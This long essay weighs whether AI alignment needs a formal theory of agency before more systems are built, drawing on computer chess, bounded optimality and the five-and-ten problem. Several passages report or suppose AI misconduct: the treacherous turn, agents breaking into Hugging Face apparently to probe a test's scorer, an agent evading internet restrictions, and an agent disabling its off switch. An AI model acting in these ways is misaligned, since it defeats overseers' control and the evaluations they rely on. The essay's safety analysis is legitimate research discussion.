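The example of fitness also leaves room for a position between his two views. Animal breeders use the formula R = h²S, where S is how far the selected parents differ from the average of their generation, h² is the share of the variation in a trait that offspring reliably inherit, and R is the change in the next generation. If the chosen parents are 4 cm taller than average and h² is 0.5, their offspring should be about 2 cm taller than the previous generation's average. The breeder has to measure h² but doesn't need an equation for fitness. A theory of agents might be useful in the same way, by stating a simple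 relation between quantities that experimenters would have to measure in real systems, so theorists and experimenters would have to work together.

### Confused about what?

Cole Wyeth works on agent foundations but objects to one of the field's most common slogans. In *We are confused about agency*, which takes the slogan as its title, he writes that people usually offer it as a reason to delay AI development until mathematicians have done more work. "Confused" implies that people lack even the concepts they would need to discuss agency, and Wyeth thinks there is about a 65% chance that this is simply wrong. Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory all contain formal work on agency and share many concepts. He compares agency to life, which has some general principles and a great many different mechanisms.

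He would rather people named the particular confusions that matter for safety. For instance, it's easier to design a powerful learning algorithm than one whose knowledge people can read, and he isn't sure what "read" would mean. He also asks what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. He thinks most established research agendas already focus on a question like these, although he would leave a few very good theorists to work on the subject as a whole.

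One reply, apparently Ngo's, was that the slogan is compatible with researchers already having a theory, expected utility maximisation, whose anomalies suggest that there is a better one to find. Physicists before Einstein could make accurate predictions using space and time while still being confused about both. Wyeth answered that Einstein had started from a specific problem, the constant speed of light. He sees AI safety as more like a Moon landing, where people want a particular result. He thinks expected utility works well for ideal agents and doesn't expect a very clean theory of bounded ones.

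Another commenter argued that a correct theory of agents with some limit *b* on their resources must become the theory of unlimited agents as *b* grows. Wyeth pointed out that this only describes what a clean theory would look like if there were one. He's right, as a small example shows. Suppose a coin has landed heads three times out of three. We could estimate its chance of heads by the observed frequency, k/n, which gives 1, or by Laplace's rule, (k + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 0.8. Both rules converge on the right answer as the number of tosses grows, so knowing the unlimited case doesn't help us choose between them after three tosses. The limit here is on data rather than computation, but the difficulty is similar.

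A former alignment researcher used Wyeth's own comparison with life to defend the slogan against him. A biologist might have felt that the confusion was over once Carl Linnaeus had classified the species, even though Darwin was still to come. A biologist in 1900 had Darwin's theory but knew nothing of the networks through which genes switch each other on and off. Wyeth wondered whether he would have mistaken Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's partly correct account of adaptation for a mature theory. He suspects that people understand agency better now than they understood life in 1800, but says he doesn't know enough of the history to be sure.

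In practice, they disagree about what researchers should try to understand. The former researcher thinks that a mind able to rewrite itself might discard any particular property its designers gave it, so the designers can't tell which properties will last unless they understand minds in general. Wyeth thinks this requirement is too strong. Programmers can write programs that they can verify, even though no method can verify every possible program. Similarly, people may be able to design one trustworthy system without a theory of all minds. He considers it a mistake to study the nature of minds in order to understand trust.

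Wyeth accepts that people lack the concepts they need for alignment, so he isn't arguing against theory. But his position weakens the case for waiting, because researchers can study a specific question about correction or readable knowledge alongside the systems in which it arises. They risk picking questions that are easy to ask about today's systems and missing those that matter for systems that modify themselves.

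### Finding the gap by building

Even if specific questions are better than general ones, researchers still have to find them. One reader of Yudkowsky's rocket dialogue sided with the engineers and would build spaceplanes first. If the spaceplanes reached orbit but kept missing the Moon, the reader would bring in mathematicians to produce a rough model of orbital mechanics before the next launch.

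There is a serious argument behind this. A theorist working in advance has to guess which of very many possible concepts will matter, whereas an engineer who gets stuck knows which step failed, what information was available at the time, and how accurate a solution has to be. She may also find that an approximation is enough, such as the reader's suggestion of fitting a curve to the relationship between the Moon's position and the rocket's thrust, without any general theory of gravity.

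Dewey makes a more careful version of the same argument. He thinks that if the lack of basic theory exposes developers to unknown problems, some of those problems will probably show up as failures in earlier, weaker systems. Researchers who are thinking about advanced AI could then trace those failures back to the missing theory.

The steam engine is the usual precedent. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, and Sadi Carnot didn't publish his theory of heat engines until 1824. In modern terms, he showed that an engine taking in heat at temperature T₁ and releasing it at a lower temperature T₂ can turn at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat it takes in into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 20 °C, the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. Engineers improved their engines for a century without knowing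 this limit, and Carnot developed his theory by asking how far those engines could be improved.

But those engineers had some science to work with. Joseph Black had measured the large amount of heat that water absorbs when it boils, and he was a friend and backer of James Watt, who added a separate condenser to the steam engine in the 1760s. Watt said that Black's discovery hadn't suggested the condenser to him, but that Black's ways of reasoning and experimenting had helped. So the history supports going ahead without a complete theory while someone else investigates the basic phenomena. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* reaches a similar conclusion about getting to the Moon. In 1800, it would have been a mistake to stop people from studying orbits or to tell chemists that their work was irrelevant.

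The spaceplane plan has two main weaknesses. The first is that basic research can't be done quickly on demand. A defender of Yudkowsky's dialogue argued that mathematicians can't be expected to produce orbital mechanics between launches. Suppose a missing theory takes ten years to develop, and the first failure that clearly points to it comes four years before developers need the theory. If they start when they see the failure, they will be six years late. The second weakness is that a fitted curve, which could save time, is reliable only near cases already observed, so many spaceplanes will miss the Moon before the curve can reliably guide one there.

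The other weakness is that the first serious failure may be irreversible. Boiler explosions killed thousands in the nineteenth century, but the survivors could investigate them and build better boilers. The reader who preferred spaceplanes thought it implausible that anyone would build one powerful enough to wreck the planet in a crash. The plan to learn from missed launches looks much worse to anyone who doesn't share that belief.

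Dewey concedes part of this. He is fairly sure that some failures won't appear in earlier systems, in particular the "treacherous turn", where a system behaves well until it is capable enough to get away with behaving badly. Earlier failures might also be too rare or come too late to help, or they might not point clearly enough to the missing theory. He still thinks it more likely that some informative failures will come early than that all will come too late.

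Recent events support him on the timing. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scorer worked. People survived this serious failure, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards. It's much less clear that the attack pointed to a missing theory. Developers can isolate their tests better and monitor the agents, which may be all this case needs. There could also be a deeper problem hidden behind it, and one incident isn't enough to tell which is true.

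### What to do early and what to do late

Researchers can make a better decision about timing if they stop treating theory as a single job. Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, looks at five effects that make the same hour of work worth more at one time than at another:

- *Nearsightedness*: people see nearby problems more clearly than distant ones, so later work is better aimed.
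- *Course setting*: it's cheaper to change a field's direction before people have invested in the wrong one.
- *Self-improvement*: people who learn a skill early can use it for longer.
- *Growth*: early recruits can bring in others.
- *Serial depth*: some work consists of steps that have to happen one after another, so adding more people later can't make up for a late start.

Ord recommended spending the following decade, which ended in 2024, mainly on setting the course, improving skills and growing the field, and leaving more of the direct research on specific risks until afterwards.

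The best reason to start on theory early is serial depth, meaning that some steps can't begin until others are finished. Mathematicians can't prove a theorem about correction until someone has defined correction, and the first few definitions may be wrong. Ten times as many people won't necessarily get through these steps ten times as fast. Nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing what future systems will be like, is a reason to leave other parts until later. When MIRI wrote its agenda in 2014, nobody could have known that the leading systems would be language models, so any theory that depended on the details of the architecture would have been a gamble.

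These effects support early work on questions that will matter whatever people build, such as what it means for a system to accept correction. Work on how a particular kind of network represents its goals is better done once such networks exist. Neither point is a reason for everyone to do the same kind of work. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty should affect the whole portfolio of work people do to prepare. A long theoretical project could be useful if the transformation is decades away, but practical measures may be the only ones ready in time if it is only a few years away.

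### What waiting would mean in 2026

Very few people are working on the theory that everyone else would be waiting for. A public count of technical AI safety research for 2025 lists ten outputs under agent foundations and six under a related programme, Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which has three full-time researchers. It lists 44 outputs for one technique for reading the internal activity of networks, and estimates that over 500 people work on adjusting the behaviour of trained models. These figures are rough, because the compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, but the gap is very large.

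One reason for the gap is that funders and training programmes want results quickly. AFFINE, which was set up to make room for slower work, found that most programmes expect research within months. According to *affine a retrospective*, newcomers can meet such deadlines only if they accept an existing way of framing the problem, which steers people who could do foundational work towards easier questions. This is a problem for the plan to call in mathematicians when a gap appears, since few may have the right experience.

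MIRI no longer focuses on developing the theory. By 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares felt that their alignment research had failed. They thought some of it was producing results, but much too slowly for the time they expected to have. Wyeth says MIRI now focuses on education and communication. One early contributor to agent foundations wrote in 2026 that the field has little connection to aligning current AI systems, and that they work in it because they love the mathematics.

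If applied alignment researchers waited for a formal theory while companies kept building AI, more powerful systems would appear with fewer people trying to make them safe. The theory would arrive no sooner unless those researchers worked on it, and most of them have trained for other work.

A serious reply is that applied alignment work has helped companies build AI faster. Ngo argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities over the last decade. He thinks the approach he calls "pragmatic alignment" helped the three leading companies push towards general AI in the name of safety. If so, going ahead had a downside that its defenders tended to leave out. But researchers could choose applied projects that do less to make AI more powerful, such as better tests and monitoring. They would have to stop applied work altogether only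 if every useful project advanced capabilities to the same degree, and some clearly do so much less than others.

If the companies themselves waited, theorists would have more time, and this proposal has become less eccentric. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed with its main point. Amodei asks for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. He doesn't ask anyone to wait for a theory of agents. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. These are practical conditions that a company could meet without new mathematics. A pause until the theory is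 finished would need a test for when that is, and nobody has proposed one that both theorists and companies accept.

AI systems might shorten the wait by doing some of the mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Nobody has independently verified the collection as a whole, and OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

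If the manuscripts hold up, this kind of system could make part of agent foundations much less work. Someone who proposes a definition of correction might learn within a day that it allows an agent to disable its own off switch. If Lean has checked the proof, they also need little trust in the model that wrote it. But Lean checks only that a conclusion follows from the definitions, not that a formula captures what people mean by accepting correction, and agent foundations researchers have spent much of their time looking for the right formula. If proofs become this easy to produce, researchers should leave long calculations until later and spend more of their effort on definitions now.

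## Chess: solved in principle before it was solved in practice

Computer chess is the standard example of a problem that people could solve in principle, meaning with unlimited computing power, long before they could solve it in practice. In *MIRI’s Approach*, Soares uses it to explain why he wants a solution in principle for alignment. Chess programmers published their methods, so we can check how much the solution in principle contributed to their programs.

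In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded in *Maelzel's Chess-Player* that the Turk, a famous chess-playing machine, had a man inside it. One of his reasons was that a machine such as Charles Babbage's calculating engine works only because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no move in chess follows necessarily from the last. He added that the opponent's free choices would disrupt a machine even if its own movements were fixed.

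He also noticed that the Turk sometimes lost. In his essay in the *Southern Literary Messenger*, he wrote that a pure machine "would always win". He thought making a machine win every game was no harder in principle than making it win one.

Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, called this last argument a non sequitur. His paper also contains the concepts that Poe lacked. A *strategy* is a rule for choosing a move in any position. A machine with a strategy doesn't have to predict its opponent's moves, because it can list every legal reply and prepare for each one. The possible moves, the replies to them, and so on form a *game tree*.

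### A tree with nine endings

Shannon drew a small tree in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The table shows a tree of the same shape, with a score for how good each resulting position is for White. The scores are invented, except that the worst cases match Shannon's.

| White's move | Black's 1st reply | Black's 2nd reply | Black's 3rd reply | Worst case for White |
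|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| B | +9 | −7 | +2 | −7 |
| C | −6 | 0 | +5 | −6 |

Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so White should compare the worst cases and play A. Move B could lead to the best position in the table, but only if Black blunders. This rule is called *minimax* because White takes the maximum of the minimums. In a deeper tree, the program works backwards from the last moves, taking a minimum wherever Black chooses and a maximum wherever White does.

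A program can often find the same move with less work. Suppose it reads the table from left to right, one row at a time. Once it has found that A is worth +1 and that Black can answer B with −7, it can skip the third reply to B, because B is already worse than A. It can reject C after reading one reply. It still plays A, but has looked at six positions instead of nine. Programmers call this shortcut *alpha-beta pruning*.

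If the tree continues to the end of every possible game, the program doesn't need estimated scores. It can score a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, then work backwards to the true value of the current position. The rules ensure that every game ends, so a program that did this would play perfectly.

Shannon then estimated how much computation this would take. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 10³ possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. He imagined a computer that checked a million of these games per second, and wrote that it would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (His figures give about 10¹⁰⁶ years.) A computer a billion times faster would still need about 10⁹⁷ years. It would also be impossible to store the right move for each position in advance, since there are roughly 10⁴³ positions.

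Poe was nearly right about the principle, because a procedure that looks two moves ahead would play perfectly if it could look far enough. He overlooked the amount of computation required, which expected utility theory also leaves out.

### What Shannon proposed to build

Most of Shannon's paper is about how to program a real computer to play reasonably good chess. Shannon spends only about a paragraph on the procedure for perfect play before dismissing it as impractical. Soares, however, describes the paper as explaining how to program a computer to play perfect chess.

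His proposal was to stop the search early and estimate the value of each position it had reached. He gave a rough *evaluation function*:

score = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5ΔW + 0.1ΔM + …

Each Δ is White's number minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. W is the number of pawn weaknesses, combining three of Shannon's terms, and M is the number of legal moves. The king is worth 200 so that checkmate outweighs everything else. Shannon said that the 0.5 and 0.1 were his rough estimates, and that experiments should settle the weights.

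Even a search of three moves for each side would require about 10⁹ evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at a million per second. A program that searched this way would also play badly, since it might stop halfway through an exchange of queens and count the first capture as a gain. Human masters consider far fewer positions before choosing a move, only 44 in one of Adriaan de Groot's experiments. Shannon therefore suggested that programs should follow checks, captures and threats until the position became quiet, and spend little time on other moves.

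Practical chess programs still use minimax, but the proof that minimax plays perfectly doesn't apply to them, because it requires exact values for positions and the programs use estimates. Only experiments can show how well such a program plays.

### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, carried out Shannon's practical plan on a huge scale. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in their paper *Deep Blue*, report that its 480 chess chips examined 126 million positions per second on average in its longer searches. In three minutes it could examine every continuation about twelve single moves deep, and it followed forcing lines further. The team had come to prefer selective search after one of their earlier machines lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, who had clearly searched deeper.

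Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. The team then decided that the search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. They added some of these because of specific problems seen in the games against Kasparov and in test games against grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Design slides from the Hot Chips conference list the aims of including every evaluation term from chess books and adding terms for every known weakness of computers.

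AlphaZero, built by DeepMind, used none of this human chess knowledge. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and made it play against itself, starting with random moves. Its neural network takes a position and returns probabilities **p** for the possible moves, along with an estimate *v* of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search guided by the network then produces an improved set of move probabilities, **π**. When the game ends with result *z*, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

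(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term brings the estimate closer to the actual result. The second makes the network's initial move choices more like those the search produced, and the third keeps the weights small.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program with a hand-built evaluation function, after four hours of training on more than 5,000 specialised processors. In a match of 100 games the fully trained version won 28 and drew the other 72. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. (This doesn't mean that AlphaZero did less computing, since running a neural network takes far more work than adding up a list of features.)

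AlphaZero also learned Go, whose history is less favourable to solutions in principle. Go is also a finite game, so an unlimited computer could play it by searching the whole tree. Yet *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that nobody managed to find successful hand-written rules for judging Go positions. Programs had to learn to judge them from games, and they became better than people about twenty years after Deep Blue. The solution in principle was the same for both games, so it could not have been used to predict that Go would take two decades longer.

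### When to stop searching

All these programs need a way to decide when to stop searching. Researchers have proposed several formal accounts of how a reasoner with limited resources should do this, and chess is convenient for comparing them.

Herbert Simon proposed *satisficing*, which means setting an aspiration level in advance and taking the first option that reaches it. In the table above, a program with an aspiration level of +1 would examine A, find that it was worth +1, and play it without looking at B or C. With a level of +2, it would examine all three moves, find that none qualified, and need another rule to choose among them. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian judged that satisficing helps to describe how real decision-makers behave, but had not led to a general method for designing them.

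Russell and Eric Wefald had a more precise approach, which treats each step of thinking as an action with a benefit and a cost. The *value of a computation* c is the expected gain from choosing a better move afterwards, minus the cost of the time it takes:

VOC(c) = E[maxₐ U_c(a)] − maxₐ U(a) − cost(c),

where U(a) is the current estimate of move a's utility, and U_c(a) is the estimate after the computation.

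Suppose a program rates move A at 0.50 and move B at 0.40, on a scale where a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Ten more seconds of search would show B to be worth 0.70 with probability ¼ or 0.30 with probability ¾, which average to its current rating of 0.40. If B turned out to be worth 0.70, the program would switch to B and gain 0.20. Otherwise it would play A as before and gain nothing. The expected gain from searching is therefore ¼ × 0.20 = 0.05. If using ten seconds now lowers the program's prospects later in the game by 0.02, the search has a net value of 0.03 and the program should do it. If its clock is nearly out and using the ten seconds lowers them by 0.08, the net value is −0.03 and it should play A at once.

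If the search could never raise B above 0.48, it would be useless even if it took no time, because the program would play A regardless of the result. Alpha-beta pruning skips positions for much the same reason.

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied the idea to Othello, a simpler board game. Their program soundly beat an alpha-beta program with the same evaluation function while expanding significantly fewer positions. But the calculation relied on the simplifying assumption that the program would act after the next step of search, which they showed doesn't hold in general. For example, one step might raise B to at most 0.48, and a second might then raise it to 0.70. A program that judges one step at a time would stop too early, because the first step is useless on its own.

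Few people seem to have built on this success. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, alpha-beta and its variants continued to dominate Othello programs, as they had dominated chess.

### Deciding how long to decide

Calculating the value of a computation also takes time. Estimating what ten more seconds of search might reveal could take longer than the search itself. The program could first work out whether the estimate is worth making, but that takes time too, as does deciding whether to work it out. Thorstad (2022) calls this the regress problem: adding a reasoner's limits to a model of its decision creates another decision about how to decide, then another about that. This may be the kind of paradox Savage expected when he asked whether decision theory could account for the time and effort of thinking.

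A program can escape the regress by using a quick rule of thumb at some level, but the rule is hard to justify. I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after allowing for the resources that deliberation uses. Russell and Subramanian point out that finding the best sequence of thoughts for a single move is often harder than finding the best move. An agent that has to make the best use of its time on that move can't easily justify using a crude rule to choose its thoughts.

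Their solution is to stop asking what the agent should think and ask which program its designer should install. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that runs on the same machine does better in the intended environments:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L_M.

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, **E** is the set of environments with their probabilities, and V is the expected utility of what happens when the machine runs the program. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory, or 2²⁶ bits, can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only some of them play legal chess, but the number is finite, so at least one has the best expected results under tournament rules. That program might use a crude rule to manage its time. The rule would need no further justification, since no program that spent longer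 deciding how to use its time would do better overall. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) says he wanted a definition of intelligence that would necessarily have a solution.

The definition also accounts for the chess clock. A program that searches the whole tree would play perfectly with unlimited time. In a tournament it would lose on time before its first move, so it scores very low on V.

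Russell and Subramanian could find the best program in simple cases. Suppose a machine that sorts letters has three procedures for reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 8 seconds, the designer should install the 7-second procedure. But suppose the letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, and an unfinished procedure is worth nothing. The 7-second procedure then finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better. The best choice therefore depends on the environment as well as on the quality of the answers.

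If the designer doesn't know the deadline, she can install a program that runs the best procedure for a short deadline, then the best procedure for a deadline twice as long, and so on. On a machine that is faster by a constant factor, such a program provably does at least as well as one designed for the actual deadline. In the example with three procedures, the factor is four.

Bounded optimality moves the difficulty to the designer, who also has limited time to search for the best program. Nobody could compare all the chess programs that fit into eight megabytes, and Russell and Subramanian did not claim to know which was best. They acknowledged that their examples were very simple and that strict bounded optimality would probably be hard to achieve in larger sets of programs. They expected that the best designs would be arcane and that learning would play a large part in finding them. AlphaZero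 later fit this expectation, since its details came from training.

### What the builders used

The solution in principle gave chess programmers the game tree, the idea of working backwards from its ends, and a clear purpose for the evaluation function, which is to estimate the result of a complete search. This supports Soares, who says that such a solution is useful for the concepts it provides and that nobody intends to run it. Someone who shared Poe's confusion about how a machine could respond to an opponent's free choices would not have been ready to write Deep Blue.

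The theory was short, and Shannon did not wait for it before thinking about real computers. In one paper, he combined the basic result from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's game theory with a practical design for a chess-playing machine. He noticed straight away that the perfect procedure was no use for building one.

AlphaZero used less of the in-principle solution than Deep Blue did. It still searched a tree, but it judged a move by the average value of the positions its simulations reached, not by an exact minimax calculation. Its greatest advance was the learned evaluation. Shannon had briefly suggested that a higher-level program could adjust the weights according to the results of games, but the perfect procedure doesn't show how to do this because it involves no estimation. Silver and colleagues also credit Shannon with proposing selective search.

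Formal theories of bounded rationality contributed much less. They existed well before 1997, but Russell and Subramanian themselves wrote that there was little theory for designing strong chess programs, so engineers relied on trial and error. The engineers still faced the trade-offs that the theories describe. Campbell and colleagues explain that in ordinary chess software, a better evaluation function can make a program play worse because it takes longer to run. They avoided this by putting the evaluation on a chip, where it always took the same time. AlphaZero's search allocates limited computation by favouring moves that look promising or that it has seldom tried, but it doesn't weigh the value of each step against the computation it uses. The theories explain why these compromises make sense, but there is little sign that the designers needed the theories to find them.

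### Why alignment is harder to state

Chess also had advantages that alignment lacks. Shannon chose it partly because the allowed moves and the goal of checkmate are "sharply defined". *Computation Chess and Language in Artificial Intelligence*, a forum essay, contrasts this with natural language, where the rules are open-ended and the objectives diffuse. A system that acts in the world can't list everything that might happen, and its designers can't write down everything they want the way they can with checkmate.

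AlphaZero could learn from millions of positions because the rules gave the correct result of every game, and no move could change how the rules scored it. AlphaZero had, in effect, the indestructible box from Soares's thought experiment. Bounded optimality doesn't supply a goal either, because the formula assumes that the designer already has the right utility function.

Failures in chess were also harmless. After Kasparov won in 1996, the Deep Blue team studied the games, added features and played him again the following year.

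These differences make chess a weaker precedent for both sides. Shannon could describe perfect play in a paragraph because the rules of chess already defined the problem, so his success is poor evidence that a theory of alignment would come as easily. But the engineers who built chess programs without a theory of bounded rationality had a correct measure of success and unlimited retries, and alignment researchers can't count on either.

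## The five-and-ten problem: an agent reasoning about its own choice

A chess program can compare moves that it will never play, because the rules define the position after each legal move and the program isn't a piece on the board. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about has no such rules for its own actions. The five-and-ten problem illustrates this with a program that must take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Its only goal is to get money, and it has access to its own code and the code of the world around it. Demski and Garrabrant describe a seemingly sensible program that takes the five.

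Call the agent's output A and the money it receives U. The world is a program that returns U = 5 if A = 5, and U = 10 if A = 10. The agent follows three instructions:

1. Spend a long but limited time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If any of these proofs has x greater than y, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

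If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the five, because it finds a proof of the statement P: *if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0*. One would expect it to take the ten, since the natural proof has x = 5 and y = 10.

### How the proof works

In logic, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. Mathematicians need this rule because they want "if n is divisible by 4, then n is even" to hold for every whole number, including 3 and 6. Neither is divisible by 4, and only 6 is even, so an "if" statement whose first half is false has to count as true whether or not its second half is true.

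So if the agent takes the five, "if A = 10 then U = 0" and "if A = 10 then U = 1,000,000" are both true, whatever the ten-dollar bill is worth.

This makes P true if the agent takes the five, and the agent takes the five if it proves P. So far, that leaves open whether a proof exists. *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, settles the matter. If a system of arithmetic can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. With □X meaning "X is provable", the theorem is

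□(□P → P) → □P.

An essay in the journal Inference explains why this is surprising. If the axioms are sound, everything provable is true, so "if P is provable, then P" is true for every P. Yet the system can prove that conditional only when it can also prove P itself.

The argument about the agent then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the five.
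3. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true. A is not 10, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning used only the code of the two programs, so the agent's own proof system can carry it out.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the five.

The theorem has a short proof that relies on three standard facts about provability, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* traces to a 1939 textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. First, if the system proves X, it proves □X. Second, it proves that □(X → Y) and □X together give □Y. Third, it proves that □X gives □□X. Logicians can construct a sentence S that is provably equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Applying the three facts to S shows that □S gives □P. By assumption □P gives P, so □S gives P. S is equivalent to that last statement, so the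 system proves S. It therefore proves □S, and from that it proves P.

The second step of the argument about the agent needs a proof short enough for the agent to find in the time it has. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb’s theorem for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed, so limiting the agent’s search doesn’t by itself remove the difficulty.

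In a forum thread called *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, one commenter objected that "I am a money-optimiser" is an empirical claim, which an agent could disprove by watching itself take the five. This is a fair point about agents that learn, but the proof assumes only that the agent runs this particular code, not that it is good at getting money.

The code is a little unfair, since it takes the five when it finds a suitable proof and the ten by default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that tries short proofs first and takes whichever action comes out better in the first proof it finds. This agent takes the ten here, because the natural proof is very short. But if someone replaces the world with a more complicated program that provably does the same thing, the natural proof gets longer while the misleading one hardly does, so the agent may find the misleading one first.

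### What is missing

The agent makes no logical mistake, but it lacks a sound account of what *would* happen if it took an action that it doesn't take, in this case taking the ten. The "if" of logic doesn't provide one. Philosophers have several accounts of counterfactuals, but most describe possible situations. If the agent's code determines that it takes the five, then its taking the ten is logically impossible, just as it is impossible for a sum to come out differently.

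Conditional probability has the same problem. The probability of getting $10 given that the agent takes the ten is the probability of both, divided by the probability that it takes the ten. If the agent is certain that it will take the five, this is 0/0.

Adding a little uncertainty makes the division possible but doesn't make the answer sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because it goes right only when it is malfunctioning. If it goes left for that reason, it may never find out that the right-hand path was better.

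The problem looks easy to a programmer outside the world, who can replace the agent with a program that always takes the ten, run the world again and compare the results. To do that, she has to mark off one part of the world as "the agent" and treat the rest as a function of what that part does. The agent isn't given this division and has to work it out from inside the world.

### Acting against one's own proofs

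One repair makes the agent contradict any proof about its own action, so if it proves that it won't take the ten, it takes the ten. If its axioms are consistent, no such proof exists. There is also no proof of P. Under the world's code, taking the ten pays $10, so a proof of P would yield a proof that the agent doesn't take the ten.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe an agent that gets this protection without a separate rule. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. If it could prove that it won't take some action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false assumption. It would then take that action and contradict the first proof.

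This agent takes the ten, but it has to know whether a proof exists, which no computer can always determine. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define a good choice and don't plan to run the agent. They are more troubled that the method works only where outcomes are provable, which excludes most situations involving chance.

The protection also covers only the agent's reasoning about itself. Suppose the agent examines a program that always outputs "low" and tries to work out whether "high", "medium" or "low" would have been its best output. The agent can prove that the program never outputs "medium", so it can prove that "medium" would have led to the best outcome, and it may wrongly recommend "medium".

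Even an agent that can find every proof it needs may do badly against someone who knows this. In one game, a person and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person expects the agent to predict her choice, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

### Trying actions at random

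Another fix is to have the agent occasionally act at random. If it flips a coin between the two bills in 1% of rounds, it will take the ten about five times in 1,000 rounds and see that doing so pays $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will act at random, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the others.

This works for the two bills but fails when other people respond to what the agent is disposed to do. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it or doesn't hold it against her. So the applicant learns from exploration that stealing is profitable. But if stealing were her normal policy, the interviewer would see that and not hire her.

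Exploration also requires the agent to survive its experiments, so it is a poor remedy for the irreversible mistakes that worry people who want theory first.

### Newcomb's problem and functional decision theory

With *functional decision theory* (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) try to state directly what an agent should imagine changing when it considers an action. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results.

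They use Newcomb's problem to explain the difference from causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). In this problem, a predictor has already put $1 million in a closed box or left it empty, based on its prediction of the agent's choice. In their version, the predictor is right 99% of the time. Let p be the chance that the million is already in the box.

| Theory | Closed box only | Both boxes |
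|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1,000,000p | 1,000,000p + 1,000 |
| EDT | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 |
| FDT | 990,000 | 11,000 |

CDT again favours taking both boxes, and EDT favours taking only the closed box. FDT gives the same figures as EDT, but for a different reason. Because the predictor has an accurate model of the chooser, both compute the same function, just as two calculators adding 6,288 and 1,048 both show 7,336. If the chooser imagines her function giving a different output, she must also imagine a different prediction.

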